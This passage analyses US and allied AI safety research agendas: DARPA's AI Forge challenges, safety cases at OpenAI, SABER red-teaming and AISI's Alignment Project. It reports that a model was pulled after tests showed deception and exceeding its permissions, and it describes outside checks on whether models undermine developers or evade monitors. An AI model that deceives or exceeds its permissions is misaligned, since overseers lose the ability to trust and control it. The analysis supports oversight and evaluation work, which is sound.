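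By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It had also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether monitors would detect such behaviour. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with access to safety case documents.

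### Can a case justify a decision already taken?

A safety case argues for a conclusion, and its writers usually know which conclusion their employer wants. If the launch date is fixed, they may look for evidence that supports launching and describe contrary results as minor. If a test goes badly, they can narrow the claim until the results support it. A long document may make a weak decision look careful, and an outside reader may find it harder to challenge than a plain statement that the company decided to take the risk.

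This concern is realistic at a company that releases models quickly. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry was the habit of enumerating risks, because a team can address every risk on its list and still miss one that nobody listed.

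Defenders of safety cases can reply that companies and agencies will make these decisions anyway, often for reasons they never write down. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. Once the explanation is in writing, critics can challenge a particular step, and investigators can return to it after an accident. Even a biased argument is easier to correct if it is written down, provided someone with access to the evidence is free to criticise it.

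OpenAI's proposal includes some of that criticism. Staff would write dissents that imagine how a run might go wrong, and managers could veto the run. But managers at one company may share the same wish to launch, so the outside assessors matter more. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired see the arrangement as a retreat from Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee.

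OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and a tendency to exceed its permissions. Unfavorable test results can thus stop a launch even when a company has strong reasons to continue. The cancellation is weak support for safety cases in particular, because the news came out at about the same time as the guidelines, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

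A stronger safeguard is to decide before testing which results would rule out deployment. For the sorting agent, the agency could put in writing that two missed warnings in 300 will stop deployment, and have someone outside the project run the test. OpenAI moved in this direction on 30 November, when it proposed industry-wide limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Common limits would also make it easier for a company to stop, since its competitors would face the same limits.

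An agency that buys AI has an advantage over AI companies because it doesn't have to let the seller judge the assurance case. It could pay a separate team to write the strongest argument against deployment, then give the certifying official both the case and the argument. It could also count how often its assurance cases end in refusal or a major change. If 40 cases in a row lead to approval on the original schedule, the systems may all be excellent, but the agency should check whether anyone was free to refuse.

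## How the reports differ and how their lists change

Assurance is a new thrust for DARPA, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence devoted a chapter to it in 2021 under another name, "justified confidence". The phrase comes from an international engineering standard, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". DARPA also used the phrase at the end of its June 2026 list, where it hoped that officials could one day deploy advanced AI with justified confidence. Comparing such lists by their headings alone will therefore make them look more different than they are.

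### Several lists side by side

The commission wrote for people who run government agencies, so its chapter mixes research problems with instructions. It called for research in three of its five areas: reliable AI, teamwork between people and machines, and testing. In the other two, leadership and accountability, it mostly called for appointments and rules, such as a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every department critical to national security.

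The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan covers civilian as well as defence research. The first edition, in 2016, had seven strategies. According to FedManager's *White House Updates AI Strategy*, the 2019 edition added an eighth, on partnerships between government, companies and universities. The 2023 edition added a ninth, on international collaboration.

The 2023 edition still appears to be the latest. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which also led to AI Forge, recommended a new edition. The American Institute of Physics reported that the new edition's expected priorities include "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, wrote on 20 August that the White House science office still owed an AI plan, probably this one. According to the Wilson Center's *America's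 AI Action Plan After One Year*, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, had in January summarized the Action Plan as three priorities, none of which was research on reliable AI: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the most international of these lists. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the April 2025 conference that discussed it, and contributors came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list leaves out policy research and sorts technical problems by stage: assessing a system's risks, developing it, and controlling it after release.

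Two narrower agendas are also useful for comparison. Kraprayoon's 2025 proposal is for a consortium much like AI Forge. Safeguarded AI is a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and "sociotechnical integration" (how a technology fits the people and institutions that use it). ARIA is a civilian funder, so its programme is weak evidence of British military priorities.

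| List | Main categories | Categories with no AI Forge thrust |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chapter 7 (2021) | Robust and reliable AI; human-AI teaming; testing and evaluation; leadership; accountability and governance | Teaming; leadership; accountability |
| National AI R&D Strategic Plan (2023) | Fundamental research; human-AI collaboration; ethical, legal and societal effects; safety and security; shared data; standards and benchmarks; workforce; partnerships; international collaboration | Most of them, including collaboration and legal effects |
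| Song and colleagues, Singapore Consensus (2025) | Risk assessment; development; control | None, though one part of "control" is about society's resilience |
| Kraprayoon (2025) | Unexpected model behaviour; hardware and infrastructure security; many interacting agents | Hardware; interacting agents |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | Formal verification and the mathematics behind it; sociotechnical integration | Sociotechnical integration |
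| DARPA, AI Forge Cycle 1 (June 2026) | Interpretability; control; adversarial robustness | – |
| GovSignals, AI Forge Cycle 2 (autumn 2026) | Interpretability; control; adversarial robustness; assurance | – |

### The same problem under three names

Suppose a team wants to train the sorting agent to stop and ask the analyst whenever the agent is unsure. On DARPA's list this is a control problem. In the Singapore Consensus it would probably belong under development, because the team is changing how the system is built. The commission put it under human-AI teaming, and one of its questions there was how people and machines can recognise when to pass control to each other. The team could do the same engineering under any of these headings, but under human-AI teaming it would also study the analyst.

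The term "control" causes the most confusion. Song and colleagues use it for monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary, while DARPA's thrust also includes building models that are easier to steer. Even the narrower meaning is hard to separate from design. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of the design if the system is defined to include the filter, but a control on the system if the system is defined as the language model alone. Song and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and say they are only specifying how they use the terms.

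Only AI Forge makes interpretability a main category. The commission mentioned it only within a recommendation about robustness. Robustness and testing appear in nearly every list, although not always as headings.

That agreement is good evidence that the problems matter, but it is weaker than the number of lists suggests. If the next Strategic Plan names interpretability, control and robustness, it will be repeating the Action Plan, just as AI Forge did. The Singapore Consensus drew on earlier agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute, so it isn't independent of them either. The commission's chapter is stronger evidence because it came out before ChatGPT and today's agents, and covered systems that sort and recognise things. It already described those systems as brittle, open to attack and hard to test.

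Some categories appear in only one list because the lists have different purposes. The Singapore Consensus includes research on helping society adapt to AI, such as by strengthening economic and security infrastructure, which a defence research agency would have little reason to fund. Song and colleagues also look for "areas of mutual interest", where rivals gain by sharing results, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information, but DARPA's stated aim is American dominance in AI. These aims conflict less in practice than they seem to, because AI Forge wants its teams to release their work under open-source licences, so foreign laboratories can use it too.

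The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) offers guidance on organising federally funded research for national security and names 15 critical technologies, as Stan reported. This kind of list identifies fields in which to compete but does not specify which problems in them need solving. Open-weight AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, is not one of the 15, although university research on models' internals depends on it.

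### Four subjects without a thrust

AI Forge has never had a thrust on teamwork between people and machines, legal accountability, bias or hardware security. The interpretability challenges in the first list touch on teamwork and accountability, but the list doesn't mention bias and has no challenge about hardware.

The general defence of these omissions is that a programme with small teams and one-year projects should do a few technical things well, since other bodies write law, run personnel policy and design chips. A list that covered everything also wouldn't help anyone choose what to work on, and the Strategic Plan, which has gained a strategy with each edition, may be an example. This defence works only if somebody else takes on the missing subjects and the technical work doesn't depend on them. The four subjects differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

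Teamwork looks like the most serious gap. Suppose the analyst and the agent would each recognise 90 per cent of urgent reports working alone. If the analyst reads every report carefully and the two make independent mistakes, together they will miss only 1 per cent. But if the analyst comes to trust the agent and reads only the reports it marks urgent, both must recognise an urgent report for it to be caught. They then catch just 81 per cent, fewer than either would alone. The model is the same in both cases, so no test of the model could reveal the difference.

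In 2021 the commission noted that people trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others, and that too much information can overwhelm them. It wanted national security laboratories to run a sustained programme on human-AI teaming, including better ways to measure how people perform with AI. DARPA's list covers excessive trust in explanations but has no challenge on measuring how well people and machines perform together.

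Another part of government is working on the measurement. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office asked companies for a system to test whether people and machines together do better than either alone, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The effort, called Mystic Depot, weakens the charge that government has neglected the subject. But a testing system can only detect that the analyst has stopped reading the routine tray, so somebody still has to find out how to prevent it. Several AI Forge ideas also rely on a person to approve risky actions or answer an agent's questions, and a team can't know whether such a method works unless its experiments include that person.

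**Legal accountability** is easier to leave to others, because DARPA has no power to decide who is liable. The commission wanted agencies to audit and report on their systems, protect people who raise concerns, and hear appeals from people affected by an AI system's actions. A university can't set up any of these. DARPA uses "accountability" more narrowly. A tool might establish that Monday's wrong note caused Friday's misfiled report without settling whether the engineer, the supplier or the commander should be held responsible.

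Both kinds of accountability depend on the records a system keeps. In 2021 the commission found that agencies had trouble seeing what their systems were doing, and that suppliers wanted to know what to record. If engineers design a log without asking what an inquiry would need, it may list every action the agent took but not who gave the agent permission. AI Forge could avoid this without adding a new thrust. Its rules, according to GovSignals, let teams hire consultants with approval, so a team could pay a military lawyer to say what the log should contain.

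The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI is the obvious place for the remaining subjects, but it is short of staff, so nobody may end up working on them. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Defense Department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

Bias is partly a reliability problem, and the commission listed "unwanted bias" among the faults of AI systems in operation. Suppose the sorting agent catches 95 per cent of urgent reports in the main language but only 60 per cent of those in a dialect that accounts for one urgent report in 20. Its overall rate is about 93 per cent, even though villages where people speak the dialect get much worse warning. Any project on reliability could report its errors separately for each group with little extra work. This kind of bias doesn't seem to need a separate thrust, but it would help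 to add a requirement for such figures to the list.

Other questions about bias are legal and political rather than technical, such as whether an agency can ever justify a higher rate of false suspicion for one ethnic group. The word "bias" has also become politically awkward. AIP reported that when the White House released the Action Plan, it also issued an order pushing for language models to be ideologically neutral, which is a different concern from unequal error rates. DARPA does not say whether this influenced its list.

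Hardware security is important, but it doesn't suit AI Forge. AI Forge's projects are small, and secure hardware scored low on tractability in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. DARPA's office for microsystems and their manufacture, which appears in Marge's slides, is better placed to study chips, though the slides don't show whether it works on protecting AI models.

The omission does affect the adversarial robustness thrust. An enemy who breaks into a data centre and steals a model's weights can study the model's internals and rehearse attacks on a private copy, without sending any suspicious messages to the real system. A defence that relies on detecting probes would have nothing to detect until the final attack. Teams should test their defences against an attacker who already has the weights, though they don't have to solve the theft problem itself.

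### Fifteen challenges become nine

The table pairs each of the nine Cycle 2 challenges that GovSignals lists with the closest of the original 15, based on the challenges' titles and DARPA's descriptions of the original 15.

| Cycle 2 challenge | Closest match in Cycle 1 | Thrust in Cycle 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability:* Predict Emerging Failure | Causal interpretability for predictive diagnostics | Interpretability |
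| *Interpretability:* Establish Causal Accountability | Black-box analysis of long-horizon failures | Interpretability |
| *Control:* Enforce Authorized Bounds | Secure sandboxing | Control |
| *Control:* Verify Steerability as Objectives and Conditions Change | Verifiable steerability | Control |
| *Control:* Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation | An application of secure sandboxing | Control |
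| *Robustness:* Preserve Mission Integrity Against Adaptive Adversaries | Defending interactive AI | Robustness |
| *Robustness:* Sustain Secure and Available AI Through Compromise and Disruption | Partly, defence of multi-agent systems | Robustness |
| *Assurance:* Verify Scientific Outputs of AI Systems that Exceed Human Expertise | Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery | Interpretability |
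| *Assurance:* Maintain Defensible Mission Assurance Over Time | Predictive evaluation; credible benchmarking | Control; robustness |

Six of the original challenges have no obvious counterpart in the new list: automated interpretability, interpretability of agents, provenance, runtime control, poisoned training data and continual learning. The new titles are broader, and each of the six could fit under one, so their absence doesn't show that DARPA dropped them. For example, poisoned data is a form of compromise, and a tool that traces an agent's plans might help establish the cause of a failure.

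Many of the old challenge titles named a method or a technical object, such as sandboxing, provenance or benchmarking, while the new ones begin with a verb and describe a result that an agency wants. This gives researchers more freedom, since a team could enforce an agent's bounds with a sandbox, a monitor or a new method. It also makes proposals harder to compare, because the judges may have to choose between unrelated methods for the same challenge.

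Cycle 2 also focuses more on what happens over time. Its guiding questions are whether people can detect failures early enough to act, keep their authority over agents while objectives change, and justify "continued trust" in a system. In June, several of DARPA's challenges mentioned conditions that change during use, but two of the three thrusts ended with evidence for a decision to deploy or certify. The new assurance thrust also covers the months after that decision.

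Recovery has similarly become more prominent. The first list treated it as part of the challenges on groups of agents and continual learning, but the robustness thrust now has a general question about it, which could cover regaining control of a hijacked agent or replacing a corrupted model. The change is realistic because attackers in this field usually get through eventually.

Control of autonomous research began as an example in the challenge on sandboxes and is now a separate challenge. Two developments may have encouraged the change. In July, the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of agents could do when nobody was watching. In August, Marge listed "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, among the highlights of models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February. Neither development explains why the new challenge's title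 also mentions experimentation. That word suggests that DARPA is still thinking of laboratories too.

In June, DARPA attributed its revisions to the "fast-changing technical AI research landscape". That is a general reason to change a list, but it doesn't explain why provenance lost its title while steerability kept one. The results of AI Forge projects are unlikely to be the reason because, according to GovSignals, the forum had no active projects and no published outcomes on 26 August. On 24 October, DARPA's web page still named three areas and did not mention Cycle 2.

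### New lists every six months, projects of a year

Each project lasts 12 months, and the forum expects to invite new proposals about every six months. Marge's slides advertise "6-month venture cycles" as an alternative to rigid government purchasing that takes years. The length of the project matters more to the researchers than the time between calls for proposals.

No project was active in late August 2026, so the first year-long project can't finish before late August 2027. Cycle 3 should appear around the spring of 2027, so DARPA will probably have to write it before any project has finished. Cycle 4, in the autumn of 2027, would be the first list that could draw on completed work, though only from the earliest teams. Until then, revisions can respond to news, company research and officials' changing needs, but can draw little on AI Forge's own findings.

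Frequent changes could also make it harder for teams to continue their projects. Suppose each revision replaced a third of the challenges at random. A challenge would have a 44 per cent chance (2/3 × 2/3) of staying on the list through two revisions, so more than half of the teams whose projects spanned two revisions would finish work on a problem that was no longer listed. Their results might be just as useful, but the next step would be harder to fund. Teams whose first proposal is rejected face the same difficulty sooner, because the forum accepts a revised proposal only if it fits the current list.

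University researchers need more stability than this. A doctoral student who starts a five-year degree under Cycle 1 could see ten more lists before finishing. The White House seems to recognise the general problem, since its recent science report favours longer grants, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026).

The best argument for revising so often is that AI can change a great deal in half a year. The attack on Hugging Face began less than six weeks after DARPA published its first list, and a yearly list could not have reflected it until June 2027. But the first list included sandboxes and ways to intervene while an agent is running, the two subjects the attack made most urgent. A list of well-chosen general problems may therefore last longer than DARPA assumes, while the tests and examples for each problem go out of date much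 faster.

DARPA could therefore keep the challenges for two years and update the examples, threat models and benchmarks every six months. It could still add a challenge in an emergency. Cycle 2's broader titles would suit this schedule, since a title like "Enforce Authorized Bounds" should still make sense in 2028.

If DARPA prefers to keep changing the whole list, each edition could at least include a short record that marks every earlier challenge as kept, merged, solved or dropped and explains why in a sentence. A professor whose proposal on continual learning failed in the first cycle could then see whether to rewrite it for the robustness thrust or take the idea to another funder.

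## How priorities become funded research

A professor who finds a suitable challenge on the AI Forge list has to win a contest inside the university and pass two rounds of judging outside it. The list can influence research only through the teams that apply and the projects that the judges pick, so the competition's rules matter as much as the wording of the challenges.

### From an abstract to a demonstration

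A senior official such as the provost had to approve each university's reply to DARPA's request for information in June 2026. The University of Colorado Boulder's research office collected details of expertise, equipment and past work from across the campus, according to its *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*. DARPA also asked whether a university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected and, if not, which terms usually caused the delay. The nearly 130 replies put universities on a list of interested institutions but did not count as applications for funding.

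GovSignals describes the steps from application to result:

1. Riverside Research, which administers the forum, sends the call for proposals to members.
2. A university submits an abstract of up to five pages on one challenge.
3. The AI Forge Governing Council chooses some of the abstracts for Pitch Day.
4. The chosen teams present their projects, and the council picks the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
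6. The team works for 12 months, then demonstrates its results to the council.

Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle. If several arrive, the reviewers evaluate only the first one that meets the requirements. The university's administrators must also sign a letter of endorsement, so they can choose which team goes forward. A university with four excellent groups has to hold back three of them. This spreads the competition across more institutions, but universities make some of the most important choices between challenges in private, before the council sees any abstracts.

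The limit still allows a professor to be a co-leader on any number of abstracts from other universities, so the groups a large university holds back can join teams elsewhere.

Each abstract must also address a single challenge in a single thrust. This makes judging simpler, but many useful projects cross the boundaries. For example, a team that wants to read a sorting agent's plan from its activations and then stop the agent before it acts is working on both interpretability and control, but has to present one of them as the main point.

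The final demonstration could influence which research the council chooses, too. A tool that catches a misbehaving agent in front of the council makes a good demonstration. A finding that no current method can protect a group of agents built on one model might save the Pentagon more money, but it would be much harder to demonstrate. The council also judges the results of projects it chose, so it has some reason to see them as successes.

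### What the rules allow

In June, DARPA advertised projects of "$750K to $3M or higher", but the first cycle's cap was $1.5 million, including overhead, which is what a university charges for buildings and administration. If a university adds 60 per cent to a project's direct costs, about $940,000 is left for the research. That would pay for four researchers at $200,000 each, with some money for travel and a subcontractor.

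Teams separately estimate the cloud computing and model credits they need, which don't count toward the main budget. GovSignals gives no fixed ceiling for a project, only a requirement that the estimate be realistic and justified. This is an advantage over an ordinary grant, where a month of heavy use of a frontier model could use up the money for a researcher's salary.

The rules favour the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A team can use a similar licence if the government approves, and it must disclose any earlier intellectual property it brings into the project. DARPA hopes companies will adopt the results, and open licences make this easier because a company can put the code into a product without negotiating with a university. They also make adoption harder to measure, since the company doesn't have to tell anyone it is using the code.

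Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Someone on an H-1B work visa may be a technical lead, but only a leader or co-leader can present on Pitch Day, so a visa holder who had the idea may have to let a colleague present it. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file extra paperwork and get government approval before taking part in the pitch phase. These rules give officials more control over who works on the projects, but they also take time and keep some capable people from leading research whose results the teams are supposed to publish anyway.

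National laboratories and university-affiliated research centres, which do long-term technical work for the Pentagon, are not allowed to take part. This is odd, because DARPA had asked universities in June to list their agreements with such centres as a source of engineering capacity. Barring them keeps the money with ordinary university teams, but it also excludes organisations that could have tested a method on sensitive data.

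### When universities rank the thrusts

In June, DARPA asked universities to rank the three thrusts by interest and to explain their rankings in terms of their expertise. The answers could shift effort toward subjects that are already popular.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 70 of 130 universities ranked interpretability first, 40 chose robustness and 20 chose control. If the programme made six awards in proportion to interest, three would go to interpretability, two to robustness and one to control. The interpretability groups would then hire more students, publish more papers and rank their subject first again next time. Control might still be the greatest need, as the breaches of summer 2026 suggest, but fewer people would be ready to work on it.

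Academics may well prefer interpretability because work on small open models costs less than realistic experiments on hundreds of interacting agents. Universities also knew a funder would read their answers, so some may have given the top rank to the thrust in which they expected to win money, regardless of what interested their researchers most.

DARPA could instead use the ranking to offer larger budgets or longer projects in the least popular thrust. That would make sense if the problems there are as important as the list implies and if enough good researchers would change subject for the money. A year's funding may not be enough to persuade a professor to switch.

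The ranking has become less useful because assurance became a separate thrust in Cycle 2, and universities were not asked in June how much they wanted to work on it.

### How far the money stretches

On 26 August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The lack of projects is unsurprising if applications closed on 24 August, as the grant-listing site Granted AI reports. By 25 November, GovSignals had posted the Cycle 2 challenges but still listed no awards. However, the same page still described a schedule as due on 23 October, so it is not a reliable guide to the latest events. Riverside Research may have been negotiating with unannounced winners. If no project had started by 25 November, the first results can't arrive before late November 2027.

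If each of the 129 institutions submitted one abstract, the 15 original challenges would receive fewer than nine each on average. The real average is probably lower because some institutions won't apply. The abstracts also won't be spread evenly. If half of the institutions chose the three most popular challenges, those would receive more than 20 abstracts each, and the other 12 would receive about five each, which may include no project worth funding.

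The number of awards is a tighter limit. DARPA expects "several" a year. If that means six, nine of the 15 challenges would get no project even if the council never funded two on the same challenge. If the six awards were distributed at random, about ten challenges would get none. Cycle 2 has nine broader challenges, and six random awards would reach between four and five of them on average. That is a larger share, but a single project on "Preserve Mission Integrity Against Adaptive Adversaries" would address only a small part of that challenge.

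Funding one project on every challenge at the first cycle's cap of $1.5 million would cost $22.5 million for the original list and $13.5 million for the revised one. In October 2026, the Department of War gave a figure of $40 million for AI Forge in an announcement about its cooperation with NSF. That would pay for 26 projects at the cap if none of it went to computing or administration. At six projects a year, the money would last a little over four years.

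The announcement doesn't identify the agency that will provide the $40 million for AI Forge or give a period for the funding. The figure might still be a firm commitment, but it would be hard to know which agency to hold to it. The announcement is more definite about a network of laboratories that researchers can operate remotely, another joint interest with NSF. The department is "dedicating" $200 million to the network over several years from fiscal 2028.

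### A 2016 report and a 2022 programme

AI Forge was written to fund its own list, so an older case, in which the advisers and the funder were different bodies, is a better test of whether reports influence research. In June 2022, DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) invited proposals for AI systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules. It cites the Defense Science Board's 2016 study of autonomy as emphasising the need for trust in autonomous systems.

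In a simple example of what ANSR is trying to do, a neural network learns from pictures what a truck looks like, and engineers add a rule that trucks can't cross deep water without a bridge. If the network identifies an object in the middle of a river as a truck, the system revises its answer until it is consistent with both the picture and the rule. The rules should also make the system easier to check, because engineers can analyse a rule with formal methods that don't work well on millions of learned weights. DARPA planned to demonstrate the approach on an aircraft that surveys a crowded city without help.

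The citation shows that the board's work reached the people who wrote the programme, but it supports only their claim that trust matters. Their case for combining learning with rules rests on the known weaknesses of machine learning, the results of an earlier DARPA programme called Assured Autonomy, and some recent experiments. DARPA might well have started ANSR even if the board had never met. A programme manager can still cite a respected report when defending a budget.

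DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the teams chosen for funding in September 2023, more than 15 months after the call and seven years after the board's study. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, from the participating research institute SRI, gives SRI's share of the funding as 5.4 million. If that is in dollars, it is more than three times the cap on a first-cycle AI Forge project.

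ANSR also shows that a programme can choose a lasting problem but misjudge the technology around it. In 2022 DARPA thought the trend toward ever larger models was unsustainable and unsuited to armed forces with little computing power. It made an early version of the market-gap argument, that industry's direction did not meet the military's need for systems it could check. Four years later, AI Forge offers its teams access to the larger models that industry went on to build. The need for systems that can handle unfamiliar conditions is still on the list.

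### Programmes that were already under way

AI Forge's assurance challenges concern how to predict a system's performance from tests, a problem DARPA had already been funding work on. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) calls for mathematics that could guarantee what a generative model can and can't do. It divides the problem into three levels: a model's score on a particular problem, its performance on a class of problems, and the choice of a design to suit a given class.

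The programme usefully separates the teams that derive the mathematics from those that test whether the predictions hold on real models, and no organisation may do both. At the simplest level, a prediction must come within 5 per cent of the measured result. This is a starting point for researchers, but it is far too loose for a certifying official. A method could predict that the sorting agent will handle 99 per cent of urgent reports correctly and still pass if the true figure was 95 per cent, which would mean the agent mishandled five times as many urgent reports as predicted.

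The invitation justifies the work by citing the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI and its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires the military to limit the chance and consequences of failure. These documents explain why a defence agency should care about the problem, but the decision to use geometry and information theory was a judgement by DARPA's own staff. The work runs for three years from January 2025, so it was half finished when AI Forge's sponsors listed predictive evaluation as a critical challenge. AI Forge adds a focus on agents that work for days in changing conditions.

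Through its SABER programme, DARPA wants a team of experts who can attack the AI in military drones and ground vehicles to find out how it would fail in battle. Researchers have shown many such attacks in laboratories or simulations, where conditions are much tidier, so the risks on a real battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The team may poison data, put misleading patterns in front of cameras, or break into the system to get at its AI. Exercises last at least a week, and the attackers get anything from full access to the target to almost no information about it. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, reported that the programme would take about two years.

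DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out the programme's limits most clearly. SABER assesses weaknesses but does not develop defences, although the attacking team will share its findings with the opposing team. It covers classification and detection models but excludes foundation models. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication.

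AI Forge does nearly the reverse, with teams working openly on defences, mostly for agents and foundation models. The two programmes complement each other, but neither sends skilled attackers with security clearances against a foundation-model agent in a realistic classified exercise. An agency would want to see roughly that kind of test before it trusted the border agent with secret reports.

SABER fits both the 2021 commission's call for more funding for security and robustness research and AI Forge's robustness thrust. It can't be a response to AI Forge or the White House plan behind it, because DARPA was already answering applicants' questions about SABER in March 2025, four months before the plan came out. According to DARPA, SABER's manager explained that nobody had a well-developed way to assess AI systems already in the field, and that may be the only reason for the program.

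Another DARPA programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning. DARPA was already funding this kind of combination in 2022, so it did not need a list from 2026 to get the idea, even though CLARA is easy to match with the assurance thrust in Cycle 2.

### A British fund

Britain's AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with about £15 million for research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend. Grants could be up to £1 million each. Like the sponsors of AI Forge, AISI both ran the fund and wrote the agenda of problems it published for applicants.

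The two programmes differ mainly in who can take part and who pays. Researchers outside Britain could apply to AISI's fund, while AI Forge limits lead applicants to American universities and military academies. AISI's partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business as well as public bodies and charities. Companies that help pay for alignment research evidently have some incentive to see it done. This is only weak evidence against the broadest version of the market-gap argument, because a company may contribute to a fund to improve its reputation and still spend little on the same problems itself.

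The British agenda is also not specific to defence. A method for overseeing a capable agent could serve an intelligence agency or a bank. A civilian fund open to foreign researchers may reach more of the people who can solve problems like this, and a defence programme could save its money for work that needs military knowledge.

### Influence or coincidence

A programme may match a report because the report influenced it, because the same people shaped both, or because anyone who looked at the technology would have noticed the same weakness. Dates can rule out influence, as they do for SABER and AI Forge, but they can't prove it.

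A citation is better evidence of influence, though people often look for one after they have decided what to do. Specific shared wording is better still. Thousands of documents call for trustworthy AI, so a programme that does the same could have got the idea from any of them. The AI Action Plan named three bodies (DARPA, CAISI and NSF) and three technical topics, and within a year the same bodies were working together on AI Forge, a programme with the same topics. The plan is almost certainly why AI Forge took that form.

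The effect of the AI Forge list itself is harder to determine. According to DARPA, the programme convened the companies and agencies that agreed on the challenges. Because the programme now uses the list it helped produce to decide what to fund, a perfect match between the list and the funded projects would show only that DARPA kept to its plan. There would be stronger evidence of the list's influence if the Air Force or a company began funding work on one of the challenges and cited the list as its reason.

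The most convincing evidence would be a change in spending on a recommended topic, compared with the change for a topic the report left out. Suppose an agency's annual spending on robustness rose from $20 million before a report to $30 million after it, while its spending on an AI topic not in the report rose from $20 million to $28 million. Most of the $10 million increase for robustness probably came from general enthusiasm for AI, and at most about $2 million resulted from the report.

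Public budgets rarely allow such a comparison, so in 2021 researchers at CSET instead counted mentions of trust in the Pentagon's research projects on AI and autonomy, and found few. The count shows that trust was not yet a routine part of how the department described such work, but it is a flawed measure of spending. ANSR's invitation uses the word constantly, while AI Quantified describes a similar aim as "guaranteed performance", which a search for "trust" would miss. A programme manager can also add the word to a description without changing the research.

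The Pentagon now seems to recognise a related problem in how it judges its own laboratories. In its October announcement, it accepts that counts of activities and rates of spending don't show what a research portfolio achieved, and promises to judge its laboratories and research centres by measures that outsiders can verify. AI Forge would benefit from such measures too, because the figure DARPA advertises most, nearly 130 replies, is a count of activity.

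### Competing for attention

Funding for this research is small compared with the Pentagon's other plans for AI. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reported that the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for secure data centres, supercomputers and processors in fiscal 2027. That is about 740 times the figure for AI Forge. Congress may not grant all of it, and data centres cost more than university salaries, so the ratio doesn't measure how much officials care about each. Some of the new computers could also help this research by giving researchers with security clearances a place to test AI Forge methods on classified data.

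A Pentagon official said the request was in line with the AI Action Plan, which also led to AI Forge. The plan contains more than 90 policy actions. Whether the plan names a subject evidently doesn't indicate how much money that subject will receive.

The Department of War's AI strategy, issued on 9 January 2026 with two related memoranda, puts speed first. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the package as an agenda of "wartime speed". The strategy (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven "pace-setting projects" to begin in fiscal 2026. One, Swarm Forge, is a competition to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. According to the department's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, others will develop agents for managing battles, turn intelligence into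 weapons faster, and give staff access to generative models.

Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, so the Pentagon's work on battle-management agents was due to start before AI Forge had announced any team to study how to control them. Defenders of the strategy could argue that early use will reveal failures no university researcher would think of, and that research always lags practice in a fast-moving field. That argument is reasonable for a tool that drafts memos but weak for an agent that helps choose targets, unless people with the time and authority to test the agent are watching it closely.

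In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth cut the office that independently oversees weapons testing to 46 staff, about half its earlier size. He presented the cut as a way to remove duplicated work, and the armed services still have their own testers. SABER is meant to produce a toolkit for attacking military AI in realistic trials, and AI Forge may produce better ways to predict when an agent will fail. The office will have to learn to use both with about half the staff, while overseeing a growing number of AI systems.
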